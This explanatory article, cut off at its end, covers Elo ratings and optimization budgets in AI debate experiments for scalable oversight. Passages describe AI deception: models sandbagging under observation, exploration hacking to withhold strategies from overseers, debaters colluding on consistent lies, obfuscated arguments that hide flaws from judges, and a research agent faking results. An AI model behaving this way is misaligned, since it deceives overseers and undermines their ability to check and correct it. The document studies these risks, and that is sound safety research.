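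Pairing debaters of similar strength makes better use of a limited number of matches, since a 99 to 1 result provides little information about the size of the gap. But the strongest and weakest debaters may then never meet, so the gap between them has to be calculated by adding up smaller gaps along a chain of opponents, which is accurate only if the rating formula is correct.

Small differences between debaters are hard to measure. If the 582 debates in a match were independent, the margin of error on an even result would be about 4 percentage points, or 28 rating points. Combining a debater's four matches narrows the margin somewhat. The order of closely matched models can also depend on very few results. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies,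 could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case rather than typical noise. Rankings based on model judges were no more fragile overall than those based on crowds of people.

### The correct-side advantage and what it predicts

A single rating does not show whether a debater is better at defending right answers or wrong ones. If the correct answers are known, researchers can treat each debater as two players, one for each kind of answer, and rate them separately. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, this turns five debaters into ten players. Every debate pits a correct answer against an incorrect one, so two "correct" players never meet, and researchers compare them through their results against the "incorrect" players they have both faced.

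Call a debater's rating with correct answers *C* and its rating with incorrect answers *I*. The correct-side advantage is *C* − *I*. When two copies of the debater argue against each other, the honest copy has rating *C* and the dishonest copy has rating *I*. The judge is right whenever the honest copy wins, so the predicted judge accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*C* − *I*)/400)).

The prediction depends only on the advantage, so two weak debaters and two strong ones give the same predicted accuracy if the gap between *C* and *I* is the same. The table starts from an advantage of 200 points and changes one or both ratings.

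| Change | *C* | *I* | Advantage | Predicted judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| Both sides gain 200 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 76% |
| Only the honest side gains 100 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 85% |
| Only the dishonest side gains 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 50% |
| Only the dishonest side gains 300 | 200 | 300 | −100 | 36% |

If both sides gain equally, accuracy stays the same, however large the gain. Optimizing both sides with the same budget can therefore raise accuracy only if the honest side gains more, and lowers it if the dishonest side gains more.

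These percentages are the rating model's predictions, not measured results. One reason they could be wrong is that the model uses a single advantage for all questions. Suppose the honest side has an advantage of 400 points on half the questions and none on the rest. Accuracy is 91% on the first half and 50% on the second, or about 70% overall, which corresponds to a single advantage of about 151 points. If the dishonest side then gains 200 points on every question, accuracy falls to 76% on the first half and 24% on the second, an average of 50%. The single advantage would have predicted 43%.

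Khan and colleagues can check the prediction because they measure accuracy separately, in debates between copies of the same debater. They run these debates after the tournament, in which no debater plays a copy of itself, and they use 400 different questions.

### Why Khan and colleagues optimize for Elo and not accuracy

Khan and colleagues advise against choosing the prompts and settings that give the highest judge accuracy, because when the dishonest side concedes, accuracy rises without the judge being tested.

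An invented example shows how Elo avoids the problem. Two versions of a debater argue equally well, and the honest side wins 70% of debates in which nobody concedes. Version A never concedes, while version B concedes in 20% of the debates where it has to defend a wrong answer. When two copies of A debate, the judge is right 70% of the time. When two copies of B debate, the judge is right 76% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7), so anyone selecting for accuracy would choose B.

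When the two versions play each other, A wins 76% of the time with the correct answers and 30% with the incorrect ones. Its average win rate is 53%, so B's Elo rating is about 21 points lower. Selecting for Elo would favor A, the version that tries to win with both correct and incorrect answers.

Khan and colleagues used small Swiss tournaments in this way to compare prompts. Letting the debater reason privately before it wrote its argument substantially raised the ratings of both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Adding a message in which the debater restated its assigned answer helped Claude 2.1 in particular, because the model then conceded less.

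The correct-side advantage lacks this protection. Concessions lower *I* and leave *C* roughly unchanged, so the advantage grows, just as it would if truth had become easier to defend. The overall rating can mislead in a different way, because it can rise when only the arguments for correct answers improve. *I* itself shows whether the dishonest side has become a serious opponent, so the two ratings are worth reporting separately and not only as a difference.

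### One judge, one pool of opponents

A persuasiveness rating measures how well a debater persuades a particular judge. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the tournament matches, the ratings and some of the debaters' rankings changed. The ratings were spread over a wider range when the judge was stronger.

Random errors are enough to cause such a difference. If one judge gives the better debater 76% of its verdicts, the Elo gap is 200 points. A second judge that copies the first judge's verdict half the time and otherwise flips a coin would give that debater 63%, which shrinks the gap to about 92 points even though the debaters and their arguments are identical. So a 100-point gain with one judge may be a larger improvement than a 150-point gain with another.

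Ratings from model judges may also not apply to human judges. Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had a rating of 79, which is 139 points above GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. But the two debaters got very similar results when people judged their debates, and Khan and colleagues concluded that people and language models differ in what persuades them.

Judge models may favour text from their own model family. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, judges from Google's Gemini family gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its general ability would suggest. The researchers suspect this preference is the reason, though they did not test this. Khan and colleagues looked for the same pattern and saw no clear sign of it.

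Work on chatbot rankings suggests that model judges are better at ordering chatbots than at measuring the gaps between them. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared ratings from eight model judges with ratings from human votes on 55 chatbots. The orderings agreed well, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98, but the model judges' ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. The model judges overrated strong chatbots and underrated weak ones.

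Kargi and Salinas trace much of the error to the way a judge's scores are converted into wins and losses, which counts a 9–8 preference the same as an 8–2 one. When they converted the score differences into probabilities of winning instead, the average error fell to 17.9 points. Their data are ordinary chatbot replies, so the figures may not hold for debates. Such errors still matter for the correct-side advantage, because it is a gap between ratings rather than a rank. With an error of 50 Elo points either way, a predicted accuracy of 76% could be between 70% and 81%.

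The choice of opponents affects the rating too. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline model, using each of the 20 as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Playing a varied pool of opponents reduces this problem, but the rating still depends on which debaters are in the pool. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that redundancy can bias Elo-based selection. In a debate tournament, ten near-copies of a debater that misquotes the story would raise the rating of any opponent good at catching misquotations.

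### Length and position

Because model judges favour longer arguments, a wordy debater can gain rating points without arguing any better. Asking for a certain length does not solve the problem. Khan and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot its target by 70 words, while GPT-4-Turbo kept much closer to it. Without a strict limit, the two models' ratings would partly reflect how well each keeps to a word count.

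A word limit may also remove some real persuasive skill from a rating. Kenton and colleagues warn that the cap on critique length in their 2026 training runs keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough detail.

Answer order is another source of error, because a judge may favour the first or second answer regardless of the arguments. Khan and colleagues show each finished debate to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes switched its verdict after the reversal while remaining more than 98% confident.

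Reversing the order stops the bias from favouring either debater, but doesn't remove it. A judge that always picks the first answer in close debates will split those verdicts evenly between the two sides. That pulls win rates towards 50% and shrinks the rating gaps, much as deciding those debates by coin flip would.

Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that judging both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, and they consider randomizing the order enough. The two teams' advice conflicts less than it seems to, because their single-order setups differed. Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first, so any bias towards the first answer would have directly raised accuracy. Kenton and colleagues randomized the order.

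Neither remedy fully works when the debaters take turns. The second speaker replies to what the first has just written, so reversing the transcript would make it incoherent. In Carro and colleagues' turn-taking debates, the second speaker won far more often than chance would allow in every match-up but one. To balance the ratings, they let each model open half of the debates. In the proposer–critic format, the roles fix the order, so swapping turns can't be used to separate the critic's skill from the benefit of speaking last.

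### Patterns that one number cannot represent

An Elo rating assumes that persuasiveness is a single quantity. One debater might win by piling up quotations, a second by exposing quotations taken out of context, and a third by telling a simple story that leaves little to expose. If the first beats the third, the third beats the second, and the second beats the first, each 70% of the time, then the best-fitting ratings are all equal and wrongly predict a 50% win rate for every match.

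Xu and colleagues looked for such cycles in model judges' verdicts on chatbot replies. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, about 4% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models differed clearly in quality, and about 8% did when they were similar. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case. Debate research uses weak judges on purpose and often compares debaters of similar strength, the conditions that produced the most cycles.

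Most cycles disappeared in the averages. Xu and colleagues found no outright cycle among 20 models across all instructions, with GPT-4-Turbo judging both orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo was also a contestant and tied with GPT-4o. GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so the rating model would predict the same win rate for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the actual rate was 72%.

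Ratings can fail even without cycles. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 91% of the time. A judge that gets one verdict in five wrong for reasons unrelated to the arguments could never produce a 91% win rate. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) analyses such games, where the players have a clear order but the gaps between them do not add up, and proposes scores with more than one number per player, which are harder to turn into a ranking.

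A simple Elo rating may still be good enough for many purposes. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) finds that real games, including chess, tennis and Go, violate Elo's assumptions, yet Elo and close relatives often predict the next result better than more complicated systems. Khan and colleagues also fitted their results with TrueSkill, another rating system, and the ranking of debaters did not change. Ratings are most likely to mislead when comparing debaters that have never met, such as those at opposite ends of a Swiss tournament, and the safest check is to have them debate each other.

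### When a flat win rate hides improvement

In self-play training, each side's opponent improves along with it. If a proposer learns to write better solutions while the critic learns to attack them better, the proposer may win 60% of the time throughout training, just as it might if neither had learned anything.

The remedy is to save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and have them play each other. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues match each proposer with critics saved 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later, and do the same for each critic. If later proposers do better against the same critic, the proposer has improved. By this test, the proposer improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither showed consistent progress.

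Matches between checkpoints can also reveal whether a model is cycling, meaning that it learns a new tactic that beats its latest opponent but loses to an older one. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of this, but matches between checkpoints only 5% apart could miss a slow cycle. A match between the final model and one from early in training would be a more direct test.

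## The case for optimizing both sides equally

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which introduced AI debate, proposed training both debaters equally. The two debaters share the same weights and train through self-play in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, lying against a competent opponent is a losing strategy, and training that rewards winning pushes both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. They consider the claim empirical and think it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

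### What optimal play assumes

The claim needs strong players on both sides, and an analogy with complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require) shows why. In a two-step debate about a question *q*, the first player makes a statement *x*, the second replies with *y*, and a simple program *H* acts as the judge. With perfect play, the first player wins exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

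which means that some statement *x* survives every possible reply *y*. "Some statement" assumes that the first player finds a winning statement if one exists. "Every possible reply" assumes that the second player finds a refutation if one exists. Against a weak second player, a statement only has to survive the replies that this player can come up with, so a false answer may win. A weak first player may lose with a true one.

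Longer debates have more alternating steps. With perfect play, they let a judge with little computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to about a million. The first player states the total and the number in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the second player says which. The first player then splits that half, and after about 20 splits a single number is left for the judge to check. But the second player has to know which half is wrong each time. If the first player always confines the error to one half and the second player guesses, the second player will find the error in about one in a million debates.

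Irving and colleagues therefore want the debaters to be about equally strong, and sharing weights is their way of matching them.

An early test of the debate game used images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. Shown six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit, then took turns revealing six pixels in total. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar got to try all nine wrong digits on every image. Both players chose pixels with the same search program and the same number of trial games per move, so their budgets were roughly equal, though neither was trained.

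That experiment required one player to lie, whereas the proposal itself lets both agents choose their own answers, which may be the same. Assigning a liar tests the claim that honesty is the best strategy. If the honest player beats every possible liar, the claim holds, and a debater trained to play perfectly would be honest. That inference fails if the experiment included only weak liars. On this view, the dishonest side needs at least as much optimization as the honest side for the test to be informative.

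### Nobody knows which side to favour

A developer who wanted to give the dishonest side extra training would have to know which side was dishonest, but debate is meant for questions whose correct answers aren't known. Kenton and colleagues keep the correct answers out of their 2026 debate training for this reason. They point out that anyone who had the answers would reward the model for giving them instead.

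Khan and colleagues recommend identical prompts for both sides partly because of the same ignorance, and partly because of the risks of concessions and of clues for the judge. They also argue that in reinforcement learning the debaters are copies of one model with the same goal of convincing the judge, so they should work from the same instructions. Concessions may become less of a problem, since they expect that models trained only to be helpful would argue better for wrong answers, but the other reasons don't depend on the model's character.

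Even a small difference in style can distort a test. Suppose a special prompt makes the dishonest debater use a certain phrase in 40% of debates, while the honest debater uses it in 10%. When only one debater uses the phrase, the judge rules against that debater, and otherwise it flips a coin. If the debaters use the phrase independently of each other, this judge is right 65% of the time without considering their arguments. It would lose this advantage in actual use, when both debaters get the same prompt.

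Irving and colleagues thought that dropping the contest and rewarding both debaters for being honest would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a program could reward, so the two debaters could collude by telling lies that are consistent with each other. In a zero-sum game, either debater can win by exposing the other's lie.

### The equilibrium in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, turn the hope for an honest equilibrium into part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their setting is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument has four steps:

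1. Debate training brings the agent close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. Near that equilibrium, the agent answers wrongly in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

In a global equilibrium, neither side could get a higher reward by switching to any other policy. Training might instead stop at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help but a very different policy would. Honesty gets a higher reward than lying only if the opponent would expose the lie, so if one side stops improving too early, the other side's best policy may be dishonest.

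Buhl and colleagues are open about what else the argument needs. The debaters must not win with false arguments whose flaws neither side can find. The human judgments behind the reward must be free of serious systematic error, since training can average out random mistakes but will reward a debater for exploiting a consistent bias. Conclusions must also be stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims don't overturn them. (Without stability, their debate protocol is still safe but often gives no answer.)

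The training must also rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it would rather keep from its overseers. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably, and Buhl and colleagues call it a major gap. They suggest, as one check, freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. So even a safety case built on training both sides might use one-sided training as a check.

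The sketch doesn't require equal budgets either. Its debate protocol comes from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover picks a subclaim to debate next and says whether its probability is too high or too low. This repeats until the question is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover gains only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

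Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can match a dishonest prover on average, but their proof gives the estimator more computation than the prover. Their upper bound on the estimator's computation includes the factor *q*·2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. The factor is 128 for two subclaims and 16,384 for four, though a strategy that needs less computation may exist. Still, the result shows a limit of the argument from ignorance. A developer who doesn't know which side is honest can't favour that side, but can always give more computation to the estimator.

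A newer protocol relies less on how the two debaters compare. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove that honesty is a dominant strategy in their game, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and a dishonest proposer says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half support it, so the proposer has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it listed as supporting the claim. A critic that picks one of the listed papers at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a misreported one, even without knowing which ones were misreported.

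If the debate goes through three levels of such claims, the critic reaches a false statement in at least one of every 64 debates on average, and 200 independent debates would expose the lie about 96% of the time. Random checks would work much less well if the proposer said that 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, because a single misreported paper could change the result. The protocol therefore lets the critic win by showing that the case is too sensitive to small errors.

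The critic's strategy doesn't depend on matching the proposer's ability, which is encouraging if the dishonest side is very persuasive. But the proof assumes that the judge evaluates the final statement correctly, and it shows only that a good honest strategy exists, not that training will find it.

### Low regret and low worst-case loss

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, ask what debaters should optimize while they are still learning. In their model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. In each round, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question, a critic argues for the opposite answer, and both see the verdict but never the correct answer.

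A debater's loss is the number of rounds it loses, and its worst-case loss is the number it would lose against the toughest possible questions and opponent. Worst-case loss is a useless target for the critic because every strategy has the same worst-case loss, even one that gives replies that help the proposer. Some rounds are irrefutable, because the proposer has the right answer and a case that no reply can defeat. In the worst case every round is like this, and the critic loses them all whatever it says.

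Regret leaves out the losses that a debater couldn't have avoided. The critic's regret is its number of losses minus the number of irrefutable rounds. The proposer's regret equals its number of losses, because a proposer that knew how the judge decides could win every round by giving the right answer with an irrefutable case.

Lechner and colleagues prove that the number of wrong answers the proposer gives can't exceed the sum of the two regrets. Suppose 60 of 100 rounds are irrefutable, the critic loses 70 rounds and the proposer loses 30. The critic's regret is 10 and the proposer's is 30, so the bound is 40 wrong answers. The bound holds here because the proposer is right in all 60 irrefutable rounds and so can be wrong only in the other 40.

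They also construct an example where minimizing worst-case loss fails badly. The proposer has two possible answers and two possible arguments, and it keeps any combination that wins. The critic always gives the reply that helps the proposer, which its objective permits. One time in four, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and a refutable argument, wins, and never changes. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are wrong, no matter how long training lasts. When both debaters minimize worst-case regret instead, the critic attacks every refutable case, and the expected total number of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

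Rewarding debaters for winning can still make sense. For any fixed set of proposals, the number of irrefutable rounds is also fixed, so a critic that wins more of the debates also lowers its regret. But the theorem does rule out relying on one well-trained debater. In the failed case, the proposer's expected loss was at most 1.5 rounds, which would have looked like excellent performance.

The theorem supports training both sides seriously, but it doesn't require their regrets to be equal. Regrets of 10 and 30 give the same bound as 20 and 20. It also doesn't guarantee that the regrets will be low. In another construction, debaters that minimize their worst-case regret can still get half of all answers wrong, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the truth, which a developer can't assume of models that might collude.

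A few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many mistakes, even when the debaters cooperate. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that cooperating debaters could learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge were perfect. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to *k* × *d*.

### Equal budgets for different jobs

The argument for equal optimization is strongest when an experimenter assigns the sides. Both debaters then have the same task, prompt and word limit, and self-play gives the model equal practice on each side. Both sides therefore receive the same amount of optimization, though one debater may still be stronger.

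Turn order can also make one side stronger. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player won 90.4% of six-pixel games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first, although the search program was the same. To offset this, Irving and colleagues suggest having the players move simultaneously, playing in both orders, or giving the disadvantaged player a few extra points, as in Go.

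If debaters choose their own answers, equal training may not keep the dishonest side strong. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Keeping older opponents in the training pool may help. Assigning sides avoids this problem because one debater always has to defend the wrong answer.

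The argument applies least well to proposer–critic debates. Suppose a proposer is right 80% of the time, the critic always attacks, and each role gets half of the training turns. Then 40% of all turns attack a right answer, and only 10% put forward a wrong one. If the proposer improves to 90%, these shares become 45% and 5%. As the model improves, it gets less practice at defending its own mistakes, one of the skills needed for a demanding test of the judge.

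In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won almost every debate before the researchers added a word limit, even though the proposer and critic shared weights and had equal shares of each batch. Slightly under two thirds of the proposer's answers were correct at the start of training, so a perfect judge would have given the critic only a little over a third of the wins.

A word limit for critics also depends only on the debater's role, so a developer can impose it without knowing which answers are right. Knowing when the game is balanced is harder, because an even split of wins would be fair only if half of the proposals were wrong, and a developer without an answer key doesn't know how many are wrong.

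## The case that equal budgets leave the sides unequal

Giving both debaters the same budget may still leave one much weaker, and it could be either one. Models trained to be honest may argue badly for falsehoods, which would make debate look more reliable in experiments than it is. But on long, complicated questions, the honest side may have the harder job, because hiding an error can take far less computation than finding it.

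### Reluctant dishonest debaters

Khan and colleagues call their debaters' frequent concessions a self-defeating bias and attribute them to training on human feedback. On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, a debater sometimes put a subtle error in a solution to reach its assigned answer, and then acknowledged the error.

Rewriting the prompts did not solve the problem on those questions. It helped more on the QuALITY stories, but small edits could have unexpected effects. Rewording part of the consultant's prompt, for example, led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. If judge accuracy were 70%, that many extra concessions would raise it by about 0.9 percentage points, a small change that could still distort a comparison between two similar set-ups.

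Concessions are easy to spot in a transcript. But a debater could also defend a wrong answer with less than its full ability, for instance by using weaker quotations than it could have found. That would raise judge accuracy too, and counting concessions would not reveal it.

The rules of the task can also handicap the dishonest side, whatever the model's character. When Khan and colleagues let debaters write arguments but not quote the story, judge accuracy fell. When they allowed only quotations, accuracy rose well above the usual level. The honest side benefits more than the dishonest side from checked quotations, but less from free prose. The dishonest side may therefore be weaker in these experiments than it would be in tasks where there is nothing to quote.

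Honest debaters also made many mistakes. Human judges picked the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and Khan and colleagues read all of those transcripts to find out why. The honest debater's poor choice of evidence contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts, and its failure to answer the opponent's points contributed to 26%. But reading only the debates that ended in wrong verdicts will mostly turn up mistakes by the honest side, and can't show how many right verdicts came from mistakes by the dishonest side.

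### Arguing against a model's own beliefs

A debater on the dishonest side may believe the wrong answer, and its opponent may not believe the right one. Carro and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before making them debate. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the researchers could measure persuasiveness but not accuracy.

The researchers started with 250 moral scenarios and 50 questions of opinion. In one scenario, a scientist realizes that the military will probably use an invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it. They put each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

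In the simultaneous format, every pair of models debated each question twice, once on each side, for a total of 1,740 debates. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The instructions forbade conceding, so open concessions should have had little effect on the results.

In a second format, the debaters took turns and one of them chose its side. Before it chose, the researchers described to it a judge who would likely disagree with its belief. A model that put duty above revenge, for example, might be told that the judge was vindictive. Models often switched to the side that such a judge would prefer, but rarely switched without the description. The actual judge did not play this character and had instructions to be objective.

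The table gives the win rates and Elo ratings from the simultaneous debates.

| Debater | Against o3 | Against Claude Sonnet 4 | Against GPT-4o | Against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 61% | 69% | 80% | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | – | 56% | 63% | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 44% | – | 56% | −35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 37% | 44% | – | −88 |

Carro and colleagues then rated each model separately when it argued for its own belief and when it argued against that belief. In both formats, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, and consultants showed the same pattern. The gap did not follow overall skill. In the turn-taking debates, it was fairly small for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest. Claude Sonnet 4 matched o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but fell well behind overall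 because it did much worse when arguing against them.

However, when GPT-5-chat compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against, it usually rated the one against as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers did not tell GPT-5-chat which argument matched the model's belief. Models also attacked their opponents slightly more when arguing against their own beliefs.

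So the models won more often with arguments that looked worse in a direct comparison. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and may produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

A simpler explanation is that the models tended to believe the side that was easier to defend. One scenario asks whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. All four debaters and the judge probably believe the answer is no, so whoever argues for "no" will probably win, and the analysis will count this as a win for arguing from belief. The judge tended to pick the same answer whichever models were debating, which fits this explanation. The quality ratings fit it too, because a model could write a better argument for the harder side and still lose. A cleaner test would use questions on which two models disagree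 and compare how well each defends the same answer.

If belief does make a debater more persuasive, its effect on judge accuracy depends on whether the model is right. When the model knows the right answer, the dishonest copy has to argue against its belief, which helps the judge, but when the model is sincerely mistaken, the honest copy has this disadvantage and accuracy suffers. Equal budgets would remove neither effect. Experiments on questions the debaters can easily answer would mostly capture the helpful effect, even though people need oversight most when the model is wrong.

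### Models with their own reason to deceive

Khan and colleagues caution that their debaters tended to be honest, so it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A model that only pretended to be honest in training might argue for a falsehood without reluctance. With the same number of drafts, it could be a much stronger dishonest debater than the ones in these experiments.

A model could also deliberately argue badly for wrong answers while researchers were watching and argue well for them afterwards. The judge would then do worse in use than in the test, even if the researchers had carefully equalized the budgets.

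Buhl and colleagues claim that debate training limits the share of bad outputs. They assume that the model does not deliberately underperform during training, but they don't assume that it has good goals. They argue that if the reward is mostly trustworthy, a developer only needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and doesn't need to detect scheming as such.

One of their ideas for getting this evidence is to use best-of-N. A developer would draw many arguments from a trusted model and see how much the best ones improve on a single draft. A debater should be able to find at least that much improvement through further training, so one that falls short may be holding back. But the comparison can't reveal strategies that the trusted model would never produce, and Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will also need new methods for examining a model's internal workings.

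### A flaw that neither side can afford to find

A dishonest debater can win without being the better debater by making an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side has enough computing power to locate. Buhl and colleagues credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with revealing the problem in 2020 through experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think debaters are likely to drift towards such arguments in some settings, because the problem arose without anyone designing it.

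They illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast procedure called the Miller–Rabin test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody has published a fast way to find the factors of such a number, and the widely used RSA encryption system depends on this difficulty. The debate could go like this:

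1. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor.
2. Exactly one of these ten statements is false, but neither debater knows which.
3. The honest debater has to pick one range to challenge. If each is equally likely to contain the factor, it has a 10% chance of picking the right one.
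4. The dishonest debater divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the process repeats.

After three rounds, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the debate is still about a range containing the factor. In the other 999 cases, the dishonest debater is by then defending a true statement, and the judge will rule in its favour.

Equal budgets don't help here, because dividing a range into ten takes almost no computation, while finding the factor is infeasible. Even if both budgets were doubled, the honest side would still have to guess which range to challenge. The original theoretical case for debate avoids this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always know.

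The judge can't easily find the flaw either. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. The flawed argument will therefore usually pass a 20-step check, just as a sound one would. It doesn't help much for the honest debater to say that one of the steps must be wrong, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

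In the prime number example, the honest debater can support its answer by showing the judge the result of the fast test. It has no comparable evidence to show when its confidence comes from experience with many similar cases rather than from a short proof. Buhl and colleagues give the example of judging research plans, where a model may have good taste that it can't justify step by step.

### Writing out the whole argument

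One solution is doubly-efficient debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced in 2023. It requires debaters to write out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later explained that an honest debater with limited computing power can always win under these rules. In the example, a dishonest debater could no longer cover an enormous range of numbers in one sentence, because it would have to list a check for every possible factor, which is impossible.

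The honest side's work depends on the length of the full argument, not on the strength of the liar, and that length can be a serious limit. If each claim rests on ten others for six levels, the argument has a million basic steps. Li and colleagues point out that the judge has to consult human judgment on only one of these steps, but the debaters still have to work through them all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a debater defending a large computer program would have to explain how and why every piece works.

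### Putting probabilities on the steps

Prover–estimator debate keeps the shorter format, which follows only one branch of the argument, but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. The estimator only has to give the probability that each step is true.

In the example with ten ranges, an honest estimator that can't find the factor gives each of the ten statements a 90% probability. The prover must then pick a statement and say whether its probability is too high or too low. Since the prover can't find the factor either, it will usually pick a true statement, for which the estimate is off by 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by at most 0.01. The prover's reward is proportional to these errors, so the prover earns very little. It also loses most of its opening reward, which depends on the probability the estimator gives the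 prover's original answer. An estimator that has run the fast test will give "the number is prime" a probability close to zero.

The honest estimator pays for this with extra computation. The full version of the upper bound mentioned earlier grows in proportion to

*q* · 2³*ᑫ* · *n* · *d*² / η²,

where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, *n* is the length of the question, *d* is the number of levels and η is the extra reward that a liar might still gain. The bound counts steps in which the estimator may run the prover's own strategy. If the liar uses ten times as much computation, the bound on the honest estimator's total computation therefore rises about tenfold too.

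The number of subclaims has to be small, because with 99 of them the factor *q* · 2³*ᑫ* has 92 digits. The permitted extra reward also has to be small, because the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks as debates get longer. In the theorem about accuracy, the prover answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time, and η is ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. To guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, 1/η² is about 655 million. This is only an upper bound, but it allows a large inequality between two sides that the theory describes as comparable.

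An honest prover is in a better position, because it can beat an estimator of any size if it can answer every subclaim in its own argument and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the conclusion's probability is off by at most ρε, for a reasonably small ρ.

A chain of ten steps that must all be true has a ρ of 10. Suppose all ten are true, but a dishonest estimator claims that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each step a 90% probability of being true, which is off by only 0.1, but gives the conclusion a probability of zero. The honest prover can expose only a small error at each step. The protocol increases rewards from one level to the next so that catching the estimator later outweighs earlier losses, but this works only if ρ stays within the limit set by the designers.

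Some true arguments will therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one, and rejecting both is safer. Mathematical proofs are unstable because a single wrong step can ruin them, so the researchers suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who were not original authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition given above.

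### Checking at random, with the right odds

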